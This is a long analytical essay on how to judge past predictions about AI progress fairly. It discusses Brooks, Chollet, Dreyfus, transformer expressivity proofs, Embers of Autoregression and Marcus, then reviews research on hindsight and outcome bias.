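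In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed the standard for a different forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, now counts services with remote operators. This makes the forecast easier to refute, which is the right direction for a judge to lean. But the change did not put his forecast at risk, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025, planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, and would then have had to expand fivefold in a year.

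He did not use the same looser meaning of "driverless" for the forecast about a single city, where it would probably have made him wrong. The word should have the same meaning for both forecasts, whether strict or loose, and he should report what happens to each either way.

In the same post, Brooks judged seven forecasts before their dates had arrived. He marked one wrong, that space companies would be flying tourists more than once a week by 2026, and six right, including that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so that call is about as safe as an early call can be. But a claim that something won't happen before 2028 can still fail until the last day of 2027. Scott Alexander had to withdraw an early claim of victory in his bet on AI pictures, and Brooks would lose nothing by marking the six "very likely right" until their dates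 arrive.

Brooks has several advantages as his own judge. He knows what he meant, he has worked in AI for 50 years, and he admits mistakes. His dated comments also show readers exactly where he changed his approach, which makes it possible to criticise the taxi verdict. But many of the mistakes he admits are cases where he was too optimistic, which fits his general view that technology arrives slowly. When a technology seemed to arrive much sooner than he had predicted, he created a new category. He also has a commercial interest, since he contrasts Waymo with his own company's robots, which work without remote operators. An outside judge for the disputed rows would fix most of these problems, and Brooks could still write the comments.

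### When a standard outlives its examples

Chollet's definition of intelligence has outlasted the puzzles he first used to illustrate it, and it may outlast the games as well. That is not a problem in itself, because the puzzles were only samples of a broader ability, and a system can master the samples without having all of the ability. But each time AI masters one of the examples, the definition's defenders should admit that AI can now do that particular thing and that the remaining gap is smaller than they had thought. *ARC-AGI-3* does some of this when it credits newer models with a degree of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

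A standard has become unfalsifiable when its defenders can't describe any result that would satisfy it, or when they would explain away any result they did describe. The simplest way to find out is to ask them to specify the next test before anyone runs it, including the pass mark, the conditions, the scores of ordinary people, and what they would conclude if an AI system passed.

After o3 did well on the first ARC puzzles, Chollet wrote that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This condition could in principle be met, but he did not say how long people must try and fail to create such a task before it counts as met. Without a time limit, a skeptic can always say that AI will fail the next puzzle. Agreeing on a limit in advance, such as two years of failed attempts, would solve this problem.

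Some standards, such as Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, could never be tested this way. People can keep using them as long as they find them helpful. But anyone who would accept no behaviour as evidence of understanding can't also use a lack of understanding to predict which tasks a machine will fail.

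## Testing whether the reason behind the prediction has held up

A prediction rarely follows from its reason alone. Someone who says that AI won't manage a task because of how it learns usually also assumes that developers will keep building it the same way and that there is no other way to do the task. If AI then manages the task, at least one of these beliefs was wrong, but the success doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem likewise argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics tests a group of hypotheses together and can't show which one is false.

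Failures are ambiguous in the same way. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical report for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) called the disappointing AI work of the day a "crucial experiment" that he thought had disconfirmed the assumption that all thinking breaks down into discrete, determinate operations. But the programs might also have failed because computers were slow, or because the programmers had chosen the wrong operations. Dreyfus also criticised Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for protecting their theory. When a person solving a logic problem did something their program couldn't, they supposed the program only needed a little more hindsight about its past actions. He compared them to ancient astronomers who added epicycles, extra circles in the planets' paths, to save a theory that didn't fit.

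### How much a result should count

Bayes' theorem shows how far a result should change someone's confidence in a reason. Suppose a judge gives a sceptic's reason a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6. If the reason is true, the judge thinks AI has a 0.2 chance of doing the task by the deadline, and if it is false, a 0.7 chance. AI then does the task. The new credence is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3.

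AI's success has halved the judge's credence in the reason but hasn't refuted it. If AI had failed, the credence would have risen to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, but only because the judge thought failure was more likely if the reason was true. That wouldn't have proved the reason either, since a rival explanation that made failure equally likely, such as high costs, would have gained just as much.

The 0.2 already includes the background assumptions. Suppose the reason applies to one way of building AI, and the judge thought there was a 20% chance that developers would switch to another. If they switch, the reason no longer applies, so the chance of success is 0.7 whether or not the reason is true. If they don't switch and the reason is true, the chance is 0.075. The overall chance of success if the reason is true is therefore 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.2.

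After the success, the judge can find out whether the developers switched methods. If they did, the credence goes back to 0.6, because the success is not evidence about the old method. If they didn't, it falls to about 0.14. The numbers are invented, but the gap between them shows why it is worth finding out how the successful system worked before deciding what its success refutes.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists could protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the change led to new predictions and some of them came true. If the changes only explained away misses, he called the theory degenerating. By the same test, a sceptic who says a system succeeded only because it had seen similar problems in training should name an unfamiliar problem that it will fail. An optimist who blames a missed deadline on regulation should expect faster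 adoption in countries with lighter rules. Forecasters make many such excuses, and some are correct. A forecast's reasoning can also hold up when its numbers don't. Benjamin Todd's AI forecast had the right drivers of progress, but its numbers were too low.

### Dreyfus on chess and rules

According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led, and he concluded that its approach was completely wrong. He expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Chess was one of his main examples.

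He argued that a good player zeroes in on part of the board, noticing that it looks promising or dangerous without checking the pieces one by one, and also counts out possible moves and replies. Programs could only count out, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead. Programmers therefore used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to ignore some of the moves, but every known one either threw away good moves or left too many to examine.

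His deeper argument was about judging a position. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what an exchange would reveal, who is attacking and much else, and some of those things depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. A complete definition of danger would therefore be circular. A programmer could avoid this by using cruder definitions, but then, he wrote, "the machine's play will be crude". He admitted that it was unclear how complete the definition would have to be for good or even mediocre chess.

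Dreyfus was describing weak programs. The one by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. But in 1967 Dreyfus himself lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack” (1967) annotated* goes through that game. Thirty years after that loss, Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The assumption that crude judgement of positions must lead to crude play was wrong. A program that searches far enough ahead doesn't need a subtle definition of danger, because it finds the line in which the piece is captured. The number of possible lines still grows exponentially with depth, so with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a computer a million times faster can look only about four moves further, counting each side's moves separately. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips only lines that can't affect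 the choice of move, can at best double that, but the added depth was enough to make up for the crude judgement.

Dreyfus had some evidence for this in 1965. He wrote in a footnote to his report that in every comparison so far, including in chess, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as those with them. Simon's optimistic reason held up no better than Dreyfus's sceptical one. Simon had expected programs to reach mastery by using the heuristics of human masters, but the event he predicted happened thirty years late, and Deep Blue relied much more on very fast search.

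Dreyfus's argument was stronger for everyday activities, such as using language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. He expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal systems like logic, but called everyday activities "totally intractable" for them. The programs that eventually succeeded at these activities learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described the two approaches as rival schools, one based on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning.

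If we take his reason to be that hand-written rules can't capture everyday skill, it passes Lakatos's test. That reason implies that no purely rule-based program will recognise objects or translate as well as people do, and none has. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who defends symbolic methods, concedes that purely symbolic systems did poorly at recognising images and speech.

But the report also concluded that major progress in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and it referred to non-digital machines. That was wrong, because today's neural networks are programs that run on digital computers. Many of Dreyfus's statements are right if "digital computer" is read as "computer following symbolic rules", but this one is still wrong. People can therefore still cite him on the limits of hand-written rules, but not of computers in general.

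### Proved limits on transformers

A mathematical proof is the most durable kind of reason for a prediction, but it applies only under its conditions, which people tend to leave out when they cite it.

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes the whole input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input increases the number of calculations it does side by side, but not the number it does one after another. That makes some step-by-step problems hard. For example, if someone shuffles five cups a thousand times, a person can find the ball by keeping track of the current arrangement, one of 120, and updating it after each shuffle. A transformer that has to answer immediately after reading the list of shuffles has nowhere to keep a running record.

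Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs, including their own, that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using a reasonable number of simple gates, some of which take a majority vote of their inputs. Following the cups is outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. The limit applies to every possible setting of the network's values, so even ideal training can't remove it. A transformer could still succeed on short lists, because the theorem is about what happens as the input grows.

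The proofs change when the model can write before answering. Each word or symbol it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for different numbers of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can do, if the standard conjectures hold |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
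| About log *n* | Perhaps slightly more, but still not tell whether a route exists between two points in any network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About *n*² | Solve the one-way street problem |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their general result is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

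CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve with roughly that many steps and roughly that much memory, respectively. The proof of the left side has the transformer imitate the machine. Each symbol the transformer writes records one step, including what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to work out where the machine is on the tape, then looks back to find what the machine last wrote there.

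This result shows that suitable settings exist for a slightly idealised transformer. It doesn't show that training will find them, and a fixed power of *n* can still be far too many steps to run.

Merrill and Sabharwal also claimed in their introduction, based on other researchers' tests, that "cutting-edge" models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not solve reasoning problems of this kind. The background assumption was that the models would answer at once or after only a little writing. That assumption stopped holding in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write long chains of intermediate steps. In May 2026, a later OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

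The theorem still holds. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview from August, places essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps inside TC⁰, and reports that with unlimited steps they can imitate any Turing machine. The theorem doesn't apply to a chatbot with its reasoning mode on, or to one that can run code, because neither meets its conditions.

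The models' success also doesn't show that they use written steps the way the proof does. In a 2024 experiment that Merrill worked on, described in Quanta Magazine, strings of dots could take the place of readable reasoning. A row of identical dots can't record where the cups are, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps just the extra calculation. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. A study of open models found that 30% to 60% of the steps had almost no effect on the answer. These findings may not apply to the best commercial models, but they make it unsafe to infer how a model reaches its answers from how well it scores.

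Kambhampati's own explanation is that the models mostly do "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the intermediate text helps them retrieve useful material. This fits the dots better than the idea of a running record does. But the explanation can't be tested if we take every new success to show only that the model had absorbed more examples. Kambhampati does propose a limit, an "inference horizon", which is a length beyond which a model can no longer follow steps reliably, and thinks that Apple's puzzles exposed it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI instead blames a quirk in how developers trained the older models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Rerunning the puzzles at much greater lengths would help to decide between the two explanations, because Kambhampati's implies that the newer models will also fail at some point.

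People can also blame the theorem for failures that it doesn't explain. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2 could not work out whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones, or whether a short row of brackets was balanced. Both kinds of problem are in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer solving them in one pass. The errors must have another cause, such as training. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

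### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) described one cause that comes from training. It argued that a system trained to predict the next word from the previous ones, which is called autoregression, would be sensitive to how common words and tasks are, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter.

Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. There is only one right answer, and how ordinary the message sounds is irrelevant. But a model that looks for the most probable answer is in effect maximising

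P(input | output) × P(output),

where the first term is how well an answer fits the coded message and the second is how common that answer is as text. If the model understood the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer. When it is less certain, the second term can decide the result. In one test the correct message said that names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. Suppose a model gives "chanted" 0.9 for fit and "changed" only 0.1, but finds "changed" twenty times as common in that sentence. It will prefer the wrong word by more than two to one.

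The results matched the prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 often appear as examples. In the later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and below 3% on all 22 others. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that how often people use a shift is largely separate from how many steps it takes to decode, which makes ciphers a good way to distinguish the effects of frequency and difficulty.

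The 2023 paper predicts that "X is harder than Y" for large language models (LLMs), not that "LLMs can't do X", and it says so in a section on what it does not argue. Many readers would still conclude from its results that LLMs can't decode ciphers. Because the claims were comparative, the experiments mostly used plain prompts and didn't try to get the best possible performance. Weak elicitation would have undermined a claim that the task was impossible, but it does much less harm to a comparison as long as both sides get the same prompt.

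The paper assumed that next-word prediction was the main influence on a model because it took up most of the training. OpenAI weakened that assumption when it trained o1 to solve reasoning problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the old tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the cipher was much higher than GPT-4's, but still fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

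The evidence on rare tasks was weaker. Earlier models had done much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% and 100%. Those scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. With unlikely messages, it was better at a cipher shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

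The 2023 paper had already said that the pattern would show up when models were not near a perfect score, so making a test harder until the effect appeared seems fair here, though such a change can look like an excuse. The follow-up also used a new measure, the number of tokens o1 produced before answering. On all four tasks that compared likely and unlikely answers, o1 tended to use more tokens for the unlikely ones. On the five tasks that compared common and rare versions, it used far more tokens for the rare version in two and about the same number for both versions in the other three. These results are decent support for the claim about unlikely answers but mixed support for the claim about rare tasks.

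The revised reason risks becoming untestable, because any success could be attributed to reasoning training and any failure to next-word prediction. It would still be wrong if models consistently did better on unlikely answers than on likely ones, or on rare tasks than on common ones, when difficulty is equal. Even if the reason holds up, that would not prove that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. According to the journal version, any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks.

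Test scores have changed a lot since 2023. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a message of nonsense words that GPT-4o had failed on. R1 decoded the message but could not encode it correctly with a shift of 3. This was a single query, so it is weak evidence of R1's general accuracy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) still discusses lower accuracy on rarer shifts, but in models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the frontier.

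Counting letters, another of the original tasks, gives better evidence of what models can do now. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) gave six models five counting problems, 100 times each. They answered 80.3% correctly without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting, so the other four must have averaged 70.5% without reasoning. The claim that language models can't count letters is now false for some models even without reasoning, and for all six when they can reason first.

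These perfect scores can't show whether unlikely answers are still harder, because there are no errors left to compare. Testing that would take harder problems or token counts, as it did with o1. Researchers are still using the underlying idea. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tests small models by asking them which shift produced a random string of letters. Every shift is equally plausible, so if a model consistently favours one, the preference comes from the model. The reason therefore still holds even though the failures that made it famous have disappeared, but the best evidence for it in reasoning models dates from 2024.

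### Marcus and the wall

In his March 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that deep learning alone would not produce AI that people could trust. Critics have quoted the title against him ever since. The essay contains a forecast about progress, a claim about reliability and a recommendation for how to build AI, and some of these have held up much better than others.

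The forecast was more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. Scaling means making models bigger and training them on more data. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

It has aged badly even with the hedge. GPT-4 came out a year later and, as a reader objected on Marcus's blog, was a significant advance on GPT-3. Reasoning models followed in 2024. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, a follow-up post about the reasoning results, concluded that everyone should now think it more likely that language models would scale "straight to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That conclusion goes further than the results justified, but they were clearly not signs of a stall.

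A defender could reply that reasoning models needed a new kind of training, so scaling alone may still have been reaching its limits. This has some merit as a point about making models bigger, but it doesn't support the title's claim, because the new training is also deep learning and GPT-4 came before it.

Marcus has also defended the essay by saying, in an interview with Communications of the ACM, that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The essay does discuss general intelligence, but its sentence about diminishing returns includes the word "already", which makes it a claim about 2022. If we accept his narrower reading, no slowdown short of AGI can vindicate the essay either. Marcus also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once ridiculed him but later talked about plateaus and admitted not knowing how GPT-5 would turn out. That shows a developer had become less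 certain, which is weak evidence that progress had slowed.

Marcus had made the same forecast before. In a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning*, he wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. None of these statements gives a date or a measure. By Lakatos's standard this is the weakest part of his case, because a forecast rules out very little if the wall can always be a little further ahead.

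His claim about reliability has held up better. Marcus argued that deep learning works best when rough results are good enough, and that it is dangerous when one error can kill someone. His GPT-3 example is well out of date. The model continued a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice by having the person drink it and die. But the general worry still applies to much better models, since even the best of them are less dependable over repeated tries than their single-try scores suggest. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. That is fair for reliability, as long as he accepts that error rates have fallen a great deal.

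Marcus's explanation for the unreliability has held up less well. He thought deep learning works well on cases similar to its training data but often fails on new ones. His main evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that newer systems can handle this kind of novelty.

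That leaves his recommendation to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on codes, as in algebra or ordinary software. He gave four reasons for such hybrids: much human knowledge is already in symbolic form, deep learning alone struggled even with arithmetic, symbols were better suited to careful reasoning, and neural networks are hard to inspect.

Whether Marcus was right depends on what counts as a hybrid. The essay counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs code is also a hybrid, as are many of today's most useful systems. Kambhampati and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof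 Nexus, for example, relies on the proof checker Lean. By this definition, his recommendation did very well even as his forecast was failing.

The stronger claim is that neural networks can't get far without such help. OpenAI's solution to the open mathematics problem counts against it. Bubeck says that the model reasoned its way to the proof in its chain of thought and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Outsiders can't fully check this, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, not the original text. If Bubeck is right, a language model did research-level mathematics without any symbolic program, which would have been very surprising on Marcus's view in 2022.

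Marcus could reply that the symbols were inside the network. The essay says that embeddings (a model's word vectors) "look remarkably like symbols". But if embeddings count as symbols, every language model is a hybrid, including GPT-3, which he was criticising. The recommendation would then be impossible to refute and would no longer be a guide to what to build.

A better test would give the same model the same problems with and without code and proof checkers, using the same amount of computing each time. If Marcus is right, the version with tools should keep a clear lead as models improve, especially on long calculations and wherever a single error matters. If the lead disappears, the symbolic tools were a temporary aid.

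## Judging the prediction by what was known at the time

A prediction can be sensible even if both it and the reason given for it turn out wrong, and another can come true by luck. A judge therefore has to ask what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence available at the time. This is hard to do fairly once the outcome is known. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes people think worse of a judgement that turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were.

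Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, point out that people should use later knowledge when they decide what to do now, but are wrong to use it when they rate someone who could not have had it. GPT-4's correct answer about the object on the table is good evidence of what machines can learn, and anyone making a forecast today should take it into account. But it can't show that LeCun was careless in 2022, because GPT-4 came out the following year.

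### The three parts of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("It had to happen") and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Suppose someone said in 2022 that AI had a 10% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. After Gemini Deep Think won it, they may remember saying 30%. They may also decide that somebody was bound to manage it because so much money was going into AI, and that they saw it coming. Looking up the old estimate would correct the memory, but they might still think the result was inevitable.

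People can misremember their own predictions within months. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked 119 people to estimate the chances of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened (CIA, 1999).

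An event seems inevitable in hindsight mostly because people can explain it. The better the explanation, the stronger hindsight bias tends to be. A surprising event can also strengthen the bias once people find an explanation that removes the surprise. For example, people explain AI progress by saying that developers kept adding data and computing power, and they explain why radiologists kept their jobs by saying that a job is more than one task. Both explanations are persuasive and may well be true, but a judge who has just read one will find it hard to believe that intelligent people in 2016 or 2020 could have missed it.

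Judging whether an outcome was foreseeable also means judging your own foresight, so self-esteem can affect the answer. Some studies find that people claim less foresight after a bad result, and others find that they claim more. One explanation Roese and Vohs discuss is that the direction depends on control, because people who were responsible for a failure say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it all along. If that is right, a forecaster who missed and the critics who quote the miss will be biased in opposite directions, and neither will be a reliable judge of how predictable the event was.

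### Fischhoff's experiment

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the classic experiment. The participants were students in Israel, and the events were ones they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It went like this:

1. Everyone read a passage of about 150 words on the situation, followed by four possible outcomes.
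2. Fischhoff assigned people at random to five groups. One group learned nothing about what happened. Each of the other four read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups believed something false.
3. Everyone used the passage to estimate the probability of each outcome, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.
4. Everyone rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale.

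The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war from one group of students.

| Outcome | Estimate from people told nothing | Estimate from people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, people gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. By Fischhoff's calculation, a report that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the *odds* people gave it. The CIA chapter describes this as a doubling of the *probability*, which is too strong. With four outcomes, the average estimate without any report has to be 25%, so the reports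 raised the average only to about 36%.

The reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome. Someone who now rereads articles about AI from 2016 will likewise notice the warnings that came true and find it easy to skip the equally confident ones that did not.

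Two further experiments answer most of the objection that these students had simply learned something from the outcome, such as that the British position was stronger than the passage made it look. In one, students who had read an outcome had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who didn't know it. The right answer in both tasks is whatever an uninformed person would say, so learning from the outcome shouldn't change it. The reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second. The instruction to ignore the outcome made no statistically significant difference.

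### How large the effect is

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's results have had mixed success. Their usual measure of the effect's size is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40.

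Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the main test. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, *d* was only 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is so lopsided around 0.12 that it may contain a misprint. This leaves it unclear whether the pooled result rules out an effect of zero.

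The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed. But it studied the same unusual combination of hindsight bias and depressive symptoms as Seda and colleagues, and reported its main result in nearly the same words, so the two papers may describe the same data. It seems safer to count one clear success and one clear failure.

An older analysis falls between them. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of *r* = 0.17, which they called small. For two groups of equal size, this converts to

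*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.35.

If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.35 means that the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 64% of those who don't know do. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. On the same assumption, Chen and colleagues' result corresponds to about 73%, and the pooled Brazilian result to about 55%.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of hindsight bias. Their estimates ranged from none to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. This suggests that hindsight will rarely make a foolish AI forecast look sensible, or the reverse. It is most likely to change the verdict in close cases, which include many of the predictions people still argue about.

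Knowing a lot about AI may not reduce hindsight bias. The 1991 analysis found less bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs report that a larger analysis from 2004, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Outcome bias

The outcome of a decision may affect what a judge thinks of the person who made it, even if the judge knows the exact odds. To isolate this effect, Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities and varied only the result (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988).

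In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

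Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four gave ratings that favoured the successes.

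Because a reader might suspect that the physician knew something more about the patient, Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. If he gambled and won, people rated his decision at 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30. If he gambled and lost, they rated it at −6.5. The bias also affected ratings of the cautious choice, which people put at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

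A forecast that gave an event an 80% chance was good if 80% was the right figure on the evidence available at the time, even if the event didn't happen. On average, one in five such forecasts will look bad.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version. The effect was large, with a *d* of 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The study used a single scenario, so the effect might be smaller for other kinds of decision. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell from this study whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it.

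Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people did not say that the outcome should be ignored. Only 44 out of 705, before a few exclusions, said that it probably or definitely should not count, and those 44 still showed the bias (*d* = 0.64). The others' ratings may reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good more than a slip in judgment. Anyone who asks several people to judge an old AI prediction should therefore first explain that they are rating the reasoning, because many will otherwise assume that the result counts too. The explanation won't remove the bias, but it makes it more likely that everyone is answering the same question.

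Outcomes are not always irrelevant, as Baron and Hershey accept. They are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the forecaster knew. Suppose a judge can't see someone's reasoning and thinks it equally likely that they are careful, and right 80% of the time on such questions, or careless, and right half the time. After one miss, the chance that they are careful falls from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

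That is a substantial drop. But if the forecaster published the evidence and the argument, the judge can assess those directly, and the miss should add little or nothing to that assessment.

### Hindsight in written accounts

Judges usually work from documents, which can contain the hindsight bias of whoever wrote them. In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), who ran one field study and three experiments around Wikipedia, point out that the bias occurs in written work as well as in individual perception. However, in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier study that found it in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in articles about other kinds of event, such as elections. It is hard to guess which kind an article about a failed AI prediction would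 resemble.

People can show hindsight bias without knowing the outcome. In two studies from the dissertation *I knew it all along*, making a plausible assumption about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as knowing it. This matters for AI because people often judge predictions before the deadline. Hinton's forecast may already seem obvious to someone who is sure that AI will soon read every scan, or obviously silly to someone who is sure that AI is a bubble.

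A judge who wants to know how things looked in 2020 should read what people wrote in 2020. A history written in 2024 is useful for finding those documents, but not for judging how clear the signs were at the time. Wikipedia is more helpful than most secondary sources because it keeps dated versions of its articles, so a judge can read an article as it stood the month before the outcome.

### When a forecaster explains a miss

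Forecasters whose predictions fail usually have an explanation, and sometimes it is right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock examined such explanations in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), which reports two studies of professional observers of world politics.

In one study, Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists and went back to the specialists once the outcomes were known. Those whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. In the other study, which was about past events, experts tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it undermined their favourite theory. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on a measure of how much they wanted simple, settled answers.

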